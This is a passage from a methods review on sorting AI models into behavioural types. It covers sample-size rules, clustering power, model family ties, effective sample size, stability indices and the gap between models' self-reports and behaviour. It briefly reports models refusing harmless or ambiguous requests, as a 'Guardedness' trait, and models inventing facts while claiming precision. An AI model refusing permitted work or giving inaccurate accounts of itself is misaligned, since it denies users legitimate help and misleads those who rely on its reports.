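To estimate power, Sharma and colleagues simulated models with two or three abilities, each covering several subjects. They varied the correlation between the abilities from 0 (unrelated) to 0.9 (nearly identical). The first statistic detected the structure in 97% of tables when the abilities correlated at 0.7, in 79% at 0.8 and in only 33–37% at 0.9. Its negative result therefore makes clearly distinct abilities unlikely, but doesn't rule out nearly identical ones. The third statistic has so little power that its result is almost no evidence either way. Without the simulation, readers could have mistaken 0.81 for strong evidence of a single ability.

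The fourth statistic, by contrast, suggests separate abilities. Models' rankings varied more from subject to subject than a single ability would predict, and about as much as they would with separate abilities that correlated at 0.5 or 0.6. But if the abilities were that distinct, the subject labels should have explained far more of the variance than they did. None of the simulated structures fits all four results. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subjects do not behave as separate abilities, although individual models' rankings shift somewhat between them.

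The simulation may explain part of this conflict. It drew abilities from a bell curve with the same spread as the real ones, but most of the real models were bunched together, with GPT-4o far below the rest and two or three models well above. Bunched models are hard to rank consistently, so their order would vary between subjects even if the models differed in only one ability.

The simulations also could not exclude abilities that cut across subjects, such as recalling facts rather than calculating, because every statistic compares subjects. They covered only groupings into two or three abilities and used item estimates from the same 29 models. The questions make up about a fifth of HLE, and results might differ on the rest. When Sharma and colleagues restored seven of the models they had removed, the labels explained 4.3% of the variance. They did not simulate a new null distribution for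 36 models, so it is unclear whether that is more than would be expected by chance.

### How many models factor analysis needs

Psychologists have many rules of thumb for sample size. *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 1999) lists recommended minimums of 100, 200 and 250 people, and advice to get 500 if possible. Other rules set the minimum at between three and ten people per item. At five models per item, Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours would need 185 models, and the 428 HLE items would need 2,140.

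MacCallum and colleagues argue that no fixed minimum sample size can be right. Factor analysis assumes that the remainders, the parts of each column that the factors don't explain, are uncorrelated across columns. In any sample they correlate slightly by chance, which distorts the loadings. This hardly matters if the factors explain most of the variance in every column, but if they explain little, the remainders are large and only a big sample keeps their chance correlations close to zero. Having several columns with high loadings on each factor also helps.

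They tested this on 3,600 simulated samples of 60 to 400 people, with 10 or 20 columns and three or seven factors. When the factors explained 60–80% of the variance in every column and there were only three of them, 60 people were enough to recover the true loadings well. With seven factors that explained 20–40%, only about 4% of samples of 60 gave a valid solution at all. Their guidelines are:

| Variance explained in each column | Columns per factor | People needed |
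|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | Several | Can be well below 100 |
| About 50% | Several | 100 to 200 |
| Below 50% | Six or seven, with few factors | Well over 100 |
| Below 50% | Three or four, with few factors | At least 300 |
| Below 50% | Few, with many factors | Well over 500 |

By these standards, Petrova and Burden's first component does fairly well, because it accounts for 60% of the variance on average and most of the 37 behaviours have high loadings on it. However, their 24 models are still far fewer than the smallest sample MacCallum and colleagues simulated. Any second or third factor, with fewer and weaker loadings, would need many more models.

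Single pass/fail items are much worse. In Sharma and colleagues' data, items had an average correlation of 0.30 with the rest of the test, which suggests that general ability explains only about 9% of the variance in a typical item. MacCallum and colleagues warn against factor-analysing large, diverse sets of test items unless the sample is very large, and recommend using fewer and better columns. Averaging items into topic scores is one way to do this.

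Even these guidelines may be too optimistic for AI models. Every simulated sample had at least three people per column, and the analysis always used the correct number of factors. Researchers studying language models rarely have that many models per column and never know the correct number of factors.

### How many models clustering needs

Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, asked the same question about clustering. They simulated groups with bell-shaped scores on two features and counted how often the average silhouette reached 0.5, a common standard for evidence of clusters. The distance between group centres, Δ, is in units of the standard deviation within a group. For two groups of equal size, k-means reached the standard this often:

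| Total cases | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 58% | 82% |
| 20 | 7% | 55% | 92% |
| 40 | 0% | 38% | 97% |
| 80 | 0% | 22% | 98% |

Separation matters far more than sample size. At Δ = 4, where the groups barely overlap, even ten cases are usually enough. At Δ = 3, more cases make detection less likely, presumably because the true silhouette is slightly below 0.5 and only small samples exceed 0.5 by luck. Methods that allow partial membership, such as mixture models, did better at Δ = 3 and detected groups every time with 120 cases.

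In the column for Δ = 1, the two groups are so close that they merge into a single peak, yet more than a fifth of the samples of ten reached the standard. Dalmaijer and colleagues found no false positives in samples without groups, but those samples had 120 cases. An average silhouette of 0.5 is much weaker evidence of groups when a study has only 10 or 20 models.

Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 cases for each expected group, provided the groups are far apart. The smallest group must also reach this size, so finding a group that makes up 20% of the population takes 100 to 150 cases. The three clustering studies compared earlier used only 11 to 19 models each. By this standard, the two that reported three groups would each need 60 to 90 models, and the one that reported six would need at least 120.

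More items can help with separation, because small differences add up. If two groups differ by δⱼ standard deviations on item j, and items are unrelated within each group, then:

Δ = √Σδⱼ²

A difference of only 0.4 on each of 100 items gives Δ = 4, but the silhouette on the full set of items would be about 0.04, too low to show the groups. Random differences also add up over 100 items, so two members of the same group would be about 14.1 apart on average, and two members of different groups about 14.7.

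Dalmaijer and colleagues advise reducing the items to two dimensions before clustering, using a method that preserves the distances between cases as far as possible. This made groups easier to detect in their simulations, but they used 1,000 cases and only 15 features. With 30 models and 100 items, the two dimensions would partly reflect chance patterns, so a researcher would need to run random data through the same steps to see how often groups appear.

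## How family ties, capability and release date shape the groups

The sample sizes recommended so far are based on the assumption that each model is independent evidence, which is rarely true of AI models. Developers build new models from existing ones, train them on much the same text and release steadily stronger ones. Each of these practices can create groups or factors that would not appear in a sample of unrelated models from one period.

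### Why models are not independent

Developers make many new models by fine-tuning an existing one on new data, merging the weights of several, or quantising one, which means storing its parameters less precisely to save memory. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, traced large family trees of fine-tuned models and found that related models share more traits than unrelated ones.

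Models without a common ancestor can also be alike. Krakauer points out that they share training text, and the companies that make them also work to raise scores on benchmarks they already know.

Anthropologists and linguists call this kind of difficulty Galton's problem. If ten neighbouring languages inherited a feature from one ancestor, the feature arose once, and counting it ten times exaggerates the evidence. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) credits Felsenstein's 1985 work on species with showing that standard tests overstate significance when the cases are related.

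Family ties can also produce clusters. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models from eight families by which questions about pictures each model got right. Results correlated at 0.67 on average between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. A clustering method set to find eight groups partly recovered the families, scoring 0.42 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A researcher who did not know the models' families could have presented those groups as behavioural types.

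### Family trees rebuilt from outputs

Outputs alone contain enough information to reconstruct much of a model's ancestry. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics, treating a piece of text as a gene and each model's way of continuing it as a variant of that gene. It works as follows:

1. Take 128 short fragments of mathematical text or computer code.
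2. Have each model continue every fragment 32 times, and keep the first four characters of each continuation.
3. For each pair of models, calculate the cosine similarity between the frequencies of their continuations, and take its negative logarithm as the distance.
4. Build a tree from the distances by neighbour joining, a standard method in genetics.

The first test used five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry is public. The tree built from the mathematical fragments matched the true one exactly. The tree built from code had the right branching but put the root in the wrong place.

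They then applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia and some Falcon models were mixed together despite coming from different developers, probably because all three families trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict scores on six benchmarks, leaving out one whole family at a time and predicting its results from the others. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average. The average correlation within single families was 0.64, so the distances also helped predict differences in ability between models of the same family. If the same distances reflect both ancestry and capability, the two are hard to separate.

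A tree is an imperfect picture of how models develop. In biology, common ancestors are usually extinct, but Mistral 7B is still in use alongside its descendants, so the method has to draw it as another leaf. Merged models have several parents, which a tree cannot show. Many closed models are also a problem because their chat interfaces insert extra text into the prompt.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared whole responses instead in *LLM DNA*. They gave 600 prompts to 305 models from 153 organisations, converted each response into an embedding, and compressed each model's embeddings into a short list of numbers. They then tested whether these lists could distinguish 83 pairs of models with a documented link from 83 random pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.98 to 0.99, depending on which encoder produced the embeddings. PhyloLM scored 0.79, and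 assuming that models from the same organisation are related scored 0.61. Each test used only about 33 pairs. Most random pairs are also easy to reject, so telling close relatives from distant ones would be harder.

Prompts made of random words worked just as well (0.99), so models in a family can resemble each other even when the prompts have no subject. If models group by family on an ethics battery, they may share a writing style rather than moral tendencies. Tieman and Markou also found almost no relationship between similar text and shared errors.

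The name of a model's developer is a poor guide to which earlier model it was built from. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's outputs stayed close to other Qwen models, but studies that define families by developer would group the retrained models with DeepSeek's.

### The effective sample size

Suppose N models come in families of m, and the scores of two models in the same family correlate at ρ. The models' average score is then only as precise as an average over this many unrelated models:

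effective sample size = N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The variance of a total is the sum of its terms' variances and the covariances between them. Each model contributes its own variance, plus a covariance ρ times as large with each of its m − 1 relatives. The total's variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated models. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated answers from a single model.

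With 24 models in families of three and ρ = 0.7, the effective sample size is 24/2.4 = 10. Adding more models from the same eight families could not raise it above 8/0.7 = 11.4. Adding four new families of three would raise it to 15.

Family ties reduce the effective sample size less for a correlation between two behaviours, because they distort it only if relatives are alike on both. The product of the two within-family correlations then replaces ρ. If both are 0.7, the 24 models count as about 12, and a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.40 for 24 unrelated models.

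Families also raise the largest eigenvalue that factor analysis can be expected to produce by chance. With 37 unrelated columns, that eigenvalue is about 5 for 24 unrelated models and about 8 for 24 models in families of three with ρ = 0.7. Ordinary parallel analysis doesn't account for this increase because it shuffles each column separately, which breaks up the families. Shuffling families as whole blocks would keep related models together. Petrova and Burden's alignment factor, with an eigenvalue of 22.28, would exceed either threshold, but a smaller second factor might exceed only the one that ignores families.

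ρ depends on the battery, so each study has to estimate it as the share of the variance among models that comes from differences between families. ρ may sometimes be small. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors were not detectably more alike within families than between them.

Research on voting reports much lower effective numbers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models in *Hidden Clones* are equivalent to about three independent votes.

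These figures exaggerate the problem for clustering and factor analysis. Models fail together largely because some questions are hard for all of them, and subtracting each column's average removes this shared difficulty. In Bugaud's data, removing the correlation of 0.53 between models from different families leaves a within-family correlation of (0.67 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.30. After allowing for the unequal sizes of the families, the 17 models would count as about 11 independent models.

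### How mixing generations creates a general factor

Release dates can make behaviours correlate even without family ties. Suppose three old models and three new ones have these scores on two behaviours:

Old: (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1)

New: (5, 7), (6, 6), (7, 5)

Within each generation, models that score higher on one behaviour score lower on the other, with a correlation of −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.71, because the new models score four points higher on both behaviours. PCA on all six gives a first component that accounts for 86% of the variance and has positive weights on both behaviours. On either generation alone, the weights would have opposite signs, indicating a trade-off. K-means with two groups would separate the old models from the new ones.

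Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its benchmark correlations. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two the same way, which raises correlations. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

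Krakauer measured how much of the general factor depends on release date. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a linear trend over release date to each benchmark's scores, and these trends explained 47% to 72% of the variance in those scores. Removing these trends reduced the first component's share to 77% and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71.

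All ten correlations were still positive, so the general rise in scores over time cannot explain the whole factor. Differences in model size might explain more of it, because companies often release large and small models at about the same time.

Krakauer also compared two periods on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise, and argues that the models within each period were released too close together for release date to matter.

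That argument is weak for the earlier period, which lasted about a year. By Krakauer's own estimate, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 34 percentage points a year, so some of the 92% could come from the same mixing of older and newer models. With seven models in each period, the difference could also be due to chance.

### What thousands of leaderboard entries are worth

Public leaderboards can ease the shortage of models, but their entries may not be independent. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models on six benchmarks. Many of these models are fine-tuned, merged or quantised versions of a few base models. They call this pseudo-replication, and warn that it makes results look too precise and biases the factors towards the dominant families.

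Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for an estimated 43% of the variation in scores, the contributor for 8.6%, architecture for 4.2% and the type of tuning for 1.9%. Benchmark difficulty cannot separate models, and when it is excluded, the contributor explains about 15% of the remaining variation. "Contributor" is a loose category that covers who submitted a model and how well they documented it, so it combines the effects of data, training methods and other habits.

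The effective sample size estimates roughly how many independent models a table of related models is equivalent to. Suppose 4,000 entries descend from 40 base models, with 100 versions of each. If ρ, the correlation between versions of the same base model, is 0.7, the entries count as about 57 independent models. If ρ is 0.15, they count as about 250, which is still more than most studies have.

A large set of variants is much better for studying what further training does to a model. For example, Hardy and colleagues found that models tagged as using a chat template (a fixed format for conversations) did better at following instructions than their general ability would predict, and worse at reasoning about long stories. The effect on instructions was very consistent across their repeated analyses, but the effect on stories was less so. Such tuning could explain the slight negative correlation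 Federiakin found between the same two abilities.

The general factor, by contrast, mainly followed model size. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 units on that factor, but with changes of 0.13 or less on five of the six benchmark-specific factors. Grouping models by their overall scores on this leaderboard would therefore largely separate small models from large ones.

### Why factor studies disagreed

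Burnell and colleagues found three abilities in AI models, while Ilić and Gignac found one dominant ability. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) say the most likely reason for the difference is that the studies sampled different models. They argue that adult humans form a fairly stable population, but that each new generation of AI models changes which abilities vary and how strongly they correlate.

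The two-generation example shows how this could happen, since one set of models gives a trade-off and a wider set gives a general factor. But the two studies also used different tests. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did not check their explanation, and checking it would require giving both sets of models the same tests and analysing each set separately.

Krakauer's comparison comes closest to such a test because it keeps the benchmarks fixed. The strength of the general factor changed between periods, but parallel analysis retained one factor in both. But with seven models, the analysis was very unlikely to detect a second.

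Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a method in which a model's profile does not depend on which other models are tested. They rate each test item from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Because researchers choose the scales in advance, the method cannot discover an unexpected dimension. Any groups formed from the profiles still depend on which models the study includes.

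### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family. This prevents large families from dominating, but it would reduce 24 models in eight families of three to eight models. The choice of which model to keep also affects the groups. There are 6,561 ways to pick one model from each of the eight families, so a researcher should repeat the analysis on many random picks and report how much the groups change.

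Giving every family equal weight also gives more influence to unusual or weak ones. When Bugaud gave each family one vote, accuracy rose from 0% to 26% on the 2.5% of questions where the best model was right but the majority was wrong. But accuracy fell from 91.7% to 90.2% on a much larger set of easy questions, 48% of the total, which cancelled out the gain. Bugaud got better results by only partly reducing the weight of large families.

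Family effects make use of all the models. The statistical model splits each score into three parts:

score = average for the item + family effect + the model's own deviation

Hardy and colleagues do this with contributors. They treat contributors' effects as draws from a bell curve, which pulls estimates based on little data towards zero. The method works poorly when most families have only one member, because the family's effect then can't be separated from the model's own deviation. Subtracting family effects can also remove the pattern a study is looking for. If Claude models share a style of work, for example, it would remove most of Claudiness.

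Biologists go further and use the whole family tree, treating close relatives as more alike than distant ones. PhyloLM or LLM DNA could supply a tree for AI models, but this risks being circular, because two unrelated models that happened to behave alike would appear as relatives, and the correction for ancestry would then discount their resemblance. Where a model's ancestry is documented, using that record is safer.

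Researchers can also remove the effect of capability or release date before grouping, by predicting each score from it and grouping models on the differences between their actual and predicted scores. In the two-generation example, subtracting each generation's average makes the old and new models coincide and leaves only the trade-off between the two behaviours. A researcher asking whether the behaviours conflict needs these adjusted scores, but a user choosing between an old model and a new one needs the originals.

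Petrova and Burden's alignment factor shares about half its variance with capability. If stronger models behave better because they understand the scenarios better, adjusting for capability also removes a real difference in behaviour.

Removing a general factor calculated from the same scores can also make the remaining scores negatively correlated. Krakauer removed it from the five benchmarks, found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted the negative correlations as trade-offs hidden beneath general ability. The subtraction alone would produce almost the same average. The general factor was the first component, which gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remaining scores then add up to about zero, which forces an average correlation of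 about −1/(p − 1) for p benchmarks, or −0.25 for five.

Only departures from that average are informative, such as the positive correlation of 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A capability score from a separate set of tests would avoid the problem.

Listing the model families in a proposed group is a quick way to check whether the group is just one family. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) sorted 20 models into three tiers by the validity of their confidence signals. The three models in the lowest tier came from DeepSeek, Google and Qwen, so that tier is not just one family, although three models are too few to establish a type.

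Repeating the analysis without each family in turn is a stricter check than leaving out one model at a time, because a single model's relatives stay in the data and can preserve the pattern. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* left out each of 17 developers in turn and compared the new loadings with the original ones, on a scale where 1 is identical and 0.95 or more counts as equivalent. At least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor every time. But the "verbosity" factor, which covers disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help, depended heavily on OpenAI's four models, and its agreement fell to 0.61 without them.

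The other four factors held up better, but at least 11 of the 17 developers had only one model in the study, and for them the test was no stricter than leaving out a single model. The test can also miss similarities between models from different developers. If OPT, Pythia and Falcon models resemble each other because they were trained on the same web archive, the other two families can still produce the same factor when any one is left out.

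## Checking whether groups are stable and predict behaviour

Leaving out one developer at a time is one way to check a proposed set of types. A full check has four steps:

1. Resample the models and the items, and repeat the analysis on each new sample.
2. Compare the new groups with the original ones.
3. If the study reports factors, compare the new loadings with the original ones.
4. Test whether the groups or factors predict behaviour that played no part in forming them.

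Steps 1 to 3 measure stability, which is whether the analysis gives the same answer when repeated. Step 4 measures validity, which here means whether the groups predict how models behave.

### Resampling models and items

The usual way to resample is the bootstrap, which draws N models at random from the N in the study, allowing repeats. A model drawn twice has a copy at distance zero, so in clustering the two look like a very tight group. *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance* (2026), which clusters 203 records of students' conversations with an AI tutor, avoids this by discarding the repeats. It clusters the remaining records and then assigns all 203 to the nearest new centre, so that the old and new groupings cover the same records. Another option is to draw a smaller sample without repeats, such as 80% of the models. If the models come in families,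 each family should be included or left out as a whole.

Resampling models tests whether a different set of models would produce the same groups. Resampling items, as in the leave-items-out test, checks whether the same models would form the same groups on a similar battery. Groups that pass one of these tests can still fail the other.

### The adjusted Rand index

A researcher can compare two groupings by counting the pairs of models that are together in both or apart in both. Suppose the original analysis gives {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and a resample gives {A, B, D} and {C, E, F}. A and B are together in both groupings, as are E and F, and another five pairs are apart in both. The groupings therefore agree on seven of the 15 pairs, or 47%.

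That looks like moderate agreement, but it is less than chance would give. Each grouping puts 6 of the 15 pairs together and 9 apart. Two unrelated groupings of this kind would agree on (6/15)² + (9/15)² = 52% of pairs on average. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

adjusted Rand index = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Here the adjusted Rand index is (0.467 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = −0.11. A value of 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) uses the index to check clusters of words against known categories and credits it to Hubert and Arabie (1985).

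With six models, the index is very coarse. Of the ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, one matches the original grouping and scores 1, and the other nine all score −0.11. Larger samples allow intermediate scores. If 24 models form three groups of eight, moving one model to another group lowers the index to 0.87. Moving three models, one from each group into the next, lowers it to 0.64.

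Results can be unstable even when their average is good. The tutoring study required a median index of at least 0.60 across 200 resamples. The two-group solution met this standard, but the middle 90% of its values ran from 0.235 to 1.000, so some resamples reproduced the groups exactly and others barely did. The six-group solution failed, although it had the best silhouette among solutions with two to six groups. The nine-group and ten-group solutions passed, but both included groups with a single record.

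Groups can also be stable when the data have no gaps. In *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, the five groups of students reappeared almost perfectly in bootstrap samples, although HDBSCAN had labelled every student as noise. With about 5,000 students, k-means will divide even continuous data in nearly the same places each time. A high stability index therefore can't replace the tests for separate types described earlier.

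### Checking one group at a time

The adjusted Rand index gives a single number for the whole grouping, so one solid group can make up for a poor one. The statistician Christian Hennig proposed a bootstrap that scores each group separately:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of models and cluster it.
2. For each original group, take the members that are in the sample and find the new group that overlaps with them most. The overlap is the number of models in both groups divided by the number in either.
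3. Repeat many times and average each group's best overlap.

By Hennig's rule of thumb, an average overlap of 0.75 or more indicates a stable group. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the group may reflect a real pattern, but it is doubtful which models belong to it. Groups with a lower average are not trustworthy. In the example with six models, the best match for {A, B, C} is {A, B, D}. Together the two groups contain four different models and share two of them, so the overlap is 0.5.

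Chance overlap is well above zero for large groups. If two unrelated groupings each divide a large sample in half, the best overlap is about 0.33. Overlap is also hard to interpret for very small groups. GPT-4o was alone in the top group that Haase and colleagues found among 11 models, and about 35% of bootstrap samples of those models would not include it. In the rest, it might well be alone again, giving an overlap of 1, but that would only confirm that one model is unusual, which isn't enough to show that a type exists.

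For a tree diagram, researchers can count how often each branch reappears. *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships* (2026) built a tree of 49 languages from recordings of speech. It then resampled each language's recordings 1,000 times and built a new tree each time:

support for a branch = number of new trees that contain it/number of new trees

The equivalent for AI models is to keep all the models and resample the items. This is stricter than Hennig's method, because a branch counts only if it has exactly the same members. A branch of eight models that gains a ninth scores 0 for that tree, while Hennig's method would give it an overlap of 0.89.

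Matching groups by overlap also avoids relying on their numbers, which clustering software assigns arbitrarily, so group 3 in one run may be group 5 in the next. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted players of a game about contributing to a shared pot into six clusters. On repeated samples of 80% of the players, the adjusted Rand index, which ignores numbering, averaged 0.86, yet players returned to their original cluster only about 30% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the numbering changed between runs, so it probably did. The study also found wide differences between players in the same cluster, so even a stable label is only a rough guide to an individual player.

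### Comparing factors

The standard measure for comparing factors is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If λⱼ and μⱼ are the loadings of item j in two analyses, then:

φ = Σλⱼμⱼ/√(Σλⱼ² × Σμⱼ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity of the two sets of loadings. Researchers usually take a value of 0.95 or more to mean that the factors are the same, and 0.85 to 0.94 to mean that they are fairly similar.

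Like cosine distance between profiles, φ doesn't subtract the average, so it can be high for factors with quite different patterns. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 in one analysis, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 in another. The items with the highest loadings in the first analysis have the lowest in the second, but φ is 1.6/1.78 = 0.90.

General factors are especially prone to this because nearly all their loadings are positive. The 37 loadings on Petrova and Burden's alignment factor average about 0.74. If someone shuffled them at random among the 37 behaviours, φ between the shuffled and original loadings would still average about 0.91. So a second study that found a general factor with φ = 0.91 would confirm only that most behaviours load on it positively, not which ones load most.

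Shuffling the items in a set of loadings gives a null distribution for φ. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used this method when testing whether AI models can stand in for people in surveys. They gave 37 models profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, including details such as age, education and role, and had each model answer four questionnaires as each employee. They extracted three factors per questionnaire from each model's answers and compared the loadings with those from 263 real employees. For the null distribution, they shuffled the items in the model's loadings 500 times, matching the factors again and recalculating φ each time.

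| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

(Seven models gave no usable factors for work performance, and two gave none for each of the questionnaires about change.)

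Work engagement has the highest average φ, but the slightly lower average for work performance is much stronger evidence. On work engagement, ten models had φ values that shuffled items could easily produce. The highest of the ten, 0.856 for Nemotron 3 Super, is just above the usual threshold of 0.85. The two questionnaires have almost the same length and number of factors, so their chance levels probably differ because of the loadings. Work engagement items tend to rise and fall together, while the performance questionnaire includes items on counterproductive behaviour.

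These comparisons are between simulated and real respondents, not between sets of AI models. Even so, any study that reports φ needs more than a fixed threshold, and shuffling the items takes almost no extra work.

### Five stable factors

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras ran most of these checks and then compared the factors with behaviour. Earlier studies had found that models' answers to personality questionnaires don't match how the models behave, but psychologists wrote those questionnaires for people. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four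 responses. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

Contreras analysed the 240 statements using runs 1 to 15, weighting each model equally, and repeated the analysis with runs 16 to 30. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors. Contreras considered this too many and compared solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replicability and ease of interpretation. The five-factor solution performed best, and 100 of the 240 statements belonged clearly to one of its factors.

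| Factor | What a high scorer claims to do | φ between halves | Correlation of self-reports with human ratings | Correlation of human ratings with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Acts cautiously and refuses ambiguous requests | 0.97 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
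| Boldness | Gives original, confident opinions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

All five values of φ exceed 0.95, but both halves contain answers from the same 25 models. If each model had a fixed, random answer to every statement, factor analysis would still find large factors, as the noise ceiling implies. It would largely find them again in the second half because the models would repeat their answers. In the real data, models' factor scores in the two halves correlated at 0.965 or more, so the halves are nearly identical.

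Contreras also repeated the analysis on each model's average answers and found φ of at least 0.99. This result and the split halves show that random variation between runs did not create the factors. Contreras treats both checks as evidence that the factors generalise to new models, but neither check includes a new model, and Contreras concedes that the five factors may depend on this set of models.

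The size of the factors doesn't show whether they are real either. Together they account for 31.2% of the variance in the statements, while the five largest components in random data from 25 unrelated models would account for about 30%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Contreras's total includes variation between runs. A fair test would put random profiles through the same procedure.

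Other checks gave weaker results. The Verbosity factor did not hold up when OpenAI's models were excluded. In a confirmatory analysis that tied each statement to one factor, the comparative fit index was 0.53, far below the usual minimum of 0.90. Letting statements load on several factors raised it only to 0.65. Contreras attributes the poor fit partly to the large number of statements per factor. With only six per factor, the index for the first analysis rose to 0.81.

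The most serious problem for sorting models into types is that their scores depend on the format of the items. Contreras wrote statements and scenarios for the same 12 topics, such as hedging and warmth. Models' scores on the two formats had an average correlation of −0.067. A researcher who grouped the 25 models by their ratings of statements would probably get very different groups from one who used the scenarios.

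### Why stability is not validity

To compare self-reports with behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor. One was a question about when the Roman Empire fell, which a model can answer with just a date or a long explanation. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. Three AI judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

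The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only 0.09 on average with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. After a correction for noise, four of the five correlations still lay between −0.18 and 0.26.

The models' self-descriptions failed most clearly on guardedness, because people and AI judges largely agreed on which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as less guarded than average, but people rated it among the most guarded.

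Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after the correction, but with 25 models the interval for the uncorrected figure runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with response length (0.12).

The choice of raters matters too. On Responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. With AI judges alone, researchers would have concluded that this factor was valid. The gap is a reason for caution but not an established effect, because it is only marginally significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for tests of the other factors).

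Song and colleagues found that questionnaires agree with each other but not with models' likely replies to users. Among people, however, questionnaire results did predict which replies a person identified with, even for people whose data had not been used to link replies to traits. The weak connection in models therefore can't be explained by questionnaires and replies to everyday questions having nothing in common.

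Asking models what they intend to do may predict their behaviour better than asking about their personality. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared models' stated intentions with what they then did. The average correlation was 0.25, at the lower end of the range for people, while Big Five personality scores had correlations near zero. However, these correlations are within each model, across different settings. They measure whether a model that states a stronger intention than usual also acts more strongly than usual. Behavioural types depend on differences between models, which Contreras tested. The correlation also varied widely, and was clearly negative for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.53).

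Types based on self-description are therefore hard to defend, however consistent they are. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits and placed them on a map of 2,000 fictional characters. The closed models mostly came out as combinations of "Hero", "Angel", "Traditionalist" and "Geek", close to characters such as Data from *Star Trek*. The paper contrasts these profiles with known failures, such as inventing facts while claiming to be precise, and warns against treating self-ratings as neutral measurements.

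Profiles built from observed behaviour avoid the gap between self-report and action, but they can still fail to predict new behaviour. For example, the EdNet student groups were built from logs of what students did, and they were highly stable. According to the paper's title, however, they tracked engagement and not mastery, so a teacher who used them to decide who had learned the material would be misled.

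### A test that types could fail

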